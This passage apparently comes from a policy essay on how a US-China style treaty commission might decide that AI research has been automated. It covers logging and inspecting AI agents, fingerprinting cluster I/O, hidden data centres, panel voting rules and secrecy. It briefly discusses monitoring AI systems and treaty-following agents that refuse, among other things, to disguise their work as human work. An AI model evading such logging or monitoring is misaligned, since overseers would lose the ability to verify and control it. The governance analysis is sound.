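According to Bot Mutiny, METR's visit to Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Visiting ten developers twice a year at that rate would take about 550 person-weeks, a year's work for around twelve people. The governments could afford that, but they would have to make their companies admit foreign inspectors, whereas Anthropic had invited METR in.

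Automation might make a laboratory easier to inspect, because an AI agent's instructions and actions can all be logged, while people often develop ideas and settle questions without leaving a record. Anthropic's policy commits the company to reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development activities and uses AI to analyse them for problems. A commission could ask for a count of human interventions from logs like these. Scher also points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

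Inspectors would need some assurance that the logs were complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. These recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how a developer had used its computing power. Inspectors would still need other records to work out who had decided to use it that way.

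None of this would reveal a laboratory that a government kept secret. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems are good enough at research that a hidden project needs chips but few experts. A small cluster is already "effectively undetectable". This gives governments an incentive to evade a trigger, because they could postpone their duties by moving their most automated research to a secret site and reporting only the rest. The missile commissions had a similar limit, since they discussed only what one side's intelligence had found, but ICBM silos were much harder to hide than a room of chips.

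### Who would decide

Under the usual rule for joint commissions, the trigger would count as met only if both governments agreed. A government that had the lead in AI development, and the most to lose from the resulting duties, could therefore block the finding.

The other government might want to block it too, because duties that stopped both countries' most advanced work would preserve the leader's advantage. Hatz's review describes an argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it would have locked in American dominance. A country a year behind in AI might reasonably deny that the trigger had been met until it caught up.

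The SCC could overcome this problem only when both countries stood to gain from agreeing. In 1978 both had early warning and space-tracking radars that they wanted to protect, so both gained from a definition. A finding that the AI trigger had been met might offer neither country any immediate benefit, although a government that feared losing control of AI would at least want its rival bound as well.

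| Rule | Who can block a finding | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Either government | A government can postpone its own duties |
| Majority vote | A large enough group of members | Useless with two parties, and countries without advanced AI could bind those that have it |
| Expert panel | Nobody, once the panel exists | The governments fight over who sits on it |
| Trigger counts as met unless both governments agree otherwise | Only both together | A government can insist on a false finding |

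Majority voting makes sense only in a treaty with many parties, because between two parties it is the same as consensus. In such a treaty, the great powers would want the kind of protection the ozone treaty gives to groups of countries.

Each government could choose two members of an expert panel, and those four could choose a fifth. In a close case the fifth member would effectively decide, so the governments would mainly compete over that seat. The evidence might also be too uncertain for good experts to agree. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic as a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

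In cases like this, the standard of proof may matter more than who sits on the panel. Suppose a treaty had used Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" test in the autumn of 2026. METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it, according to a securities filing quoted in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The treaty's duties would have begun if it required only a plausible case, but not if it required clear proof. Under a "more likely than not" rule, the panel would have argued over whether the best estimate was slightly below or slightly above two.

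The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a version of the last and boldest rule in the table. Before 1995, under the older trade agreement, GATT, a panel's report on a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed, so the loser could block it. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding replaced this with a rule diplomats call reverse consensus, under which a panel report takes effect unless all members present agree to reject it, and the winner has no reason to agree.

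Reverse consensus would stop a government from postponing its duties by refusing to agree. But the WTO applies it to the findings of an independent panel that has heard both sides, not to one government's accusation. If either party to an AI treaty could declare the trigger met, and both had to agree to undo the declaration, one party could start the duties on the day the treaty took effect. An AI treaty would therefore also need a panel, or at least require a government to produce a minimum amount of evidence before declaring the trigger met.

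The WTO's experience also shows how a determined government can get around the rule. A losing party could appeal to a standing Appellate Body, and a report under appeal did not take effect until the appeal was over. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was going beyond the agreements' text, much as American senators had complained about the SCC's 1997 texts. It blocked the appointment of new members, and from December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few to hear a case. Several governments then stopped reports from taking effect by appealing. A government that loses its veto over a commission's findings will probably try to block its appointments or budget instead.

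A more modest default might have a better chance. The treaty could provide that if a panel finds the trigger met and the governments can't agree within 60 days, the reporting and inspection duties begin but the limits on research do not. This would keep a government from escaping scrutiny by refusing to agree, or from shutting down the other's laboratories by making a false claim.

### What a finding would set off

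The 1978 definition sorted tests into permitted and forbidden ones. A finding that AI research had been automated would instead create new duties, possibly burdensome ones such as stopping all training runs above a certain size. It could also bind people who had done nothing to cause it. If the trigger applied as soon as any developer met it, automation at one American company could oblige every Chinese laboratory to stop those runs. China could not prevent that automation, whereas a country could avoid testing its own radars in an ABM mode.

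The difference is slightly smaller than it looks, because a few tests in an ABM mode could have put a whole air defence network in breach. But the government that ran the tests would have borne the consequences.

If the commission adopted its statement after ratification, and its choice between equal weights and time weights made the duties start a year earlier, senators would have some grounds to call that an amendment. They could also object to point 5, because six-monthly figures and 30-day notices are new obligations, and similar obligations helped cause the constitutional fight over the 1997 agreements.

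Negotiators could avoid much of this by attaching the definition to the treaty at signature, as the ABM negotiators did with their agreed statements in 1972. Parliaments would then approve the definition with the rest of the treaty. The commission would later decide only whether the facts met the definition, even if the consequences were serious. The American rule that a treaty means what the president and the Senate understood at the time would help the commission, because their shared understanding would be in writing.

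High stakes also tempt people to change a trigger before they reach it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a commitment to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A treaty would address this by binding the competitors too, but governments would feel the same temptation if they suspected a rival of cheating or if a country outside the treaty was catching up.

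Smaller steps would lower the stakes of each decision. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. Under the illustrative statement, a laboratory that met two tests might have to admit auditors, and one that met three might face limits on training. The laboratory where people still choose the experiments would then have auditors but no limits, which seems reasonable for a case on which honest people could disagree.

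### Arguing without giving secrets away

The SCC's privacy rule kept its discussions from the public, but not from the other government. In a commission on AI, that government may be the one a developer most wants to keep its methods from. A laboratory might have to show how its research works to support a claim that people still do most of it. A government that accused a rival of reaching the trigger might have to reveal what its spies had learned.

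*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents might help states keep their agreements, calls this a "security-transparency tradeoff". It proposes building agents that refuse instructions that would breach a particular treaty, so that rivals need to watch each other less closely. Such an agent might refuse to disguise its own work as a person's. That would be useful, but each government would still need proof that the other's agents had been built this way, and the agents would still need the commission's definition of "perform" and "most".

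METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a more practical method. METR had the right to disclose that the company had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A commission could work similarly. Its inspectors would see everything but report only a result for each of the four tests and a note on any evidence they had to leave out.

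The measurements that let Russian inspectors check the covers on American warheads without seeing underneath are a partial precedent, but a length in centimetres leaves little room for argument. By contrast, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Two governments that received only the inspectors' conclusions would have to trust the inspectors' judgment, and a government that disliked a conclusion could object that it had no way to check it.

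Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than speed. A commission can meet more often, but it cannot undo the disclosure once a rival government has learned about a successful training method. The parties could reduce this problem by choosing tests that need only simple counts, such as the number of tasks that agents finished without help, though these might measure research less well.

### Dividing the work

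A commission would be well suited to some of the job. Officials who meet regularly could decide how developers should log an agent's work, what counts as human intervention, how to report computing power, and what inspectors may take out of a building. These questions resemble the ones about telemetry recordings and radiation detectors that the START and New START commissions settled without much trouble. Neither government would gain much from a bad answer, and both would need some answer before they could exchange figures.

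The commission could also maintain the exclusions and the list of engineering tasks. If agents completed every task on a 2026 list by 2028, the commissioners could replace the tasks with harder ones, but only under a rule that kept the list about equally demanding. Without that rule, a government could postpone the trigger forever by adding tasks that no AI system could yet do.

Negotiators would have to settle other questions before signature:

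- whether people who choose the experiments are enough to keep the trigger from being met
- whether one developer can start the duties for everyone
- how strong the evidence has to be
- what happens while the parties disagree
- which duties follow from which finding

Each of these could move the start of the duties by months or years and favour one country over the other. A commission that decides by consensus would have no good way to resolve them, and a parliament would be right to want a say in them.

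Negotiators would probably be most tempted to put off the choice of experiments. If two delegations could not agree on it, they might leave "perform" undefined and promise to work out the criteria in the commission. The SALT II negotiators did this with future heavy bombers, but their task was easier because they already knew what a bomber was for.
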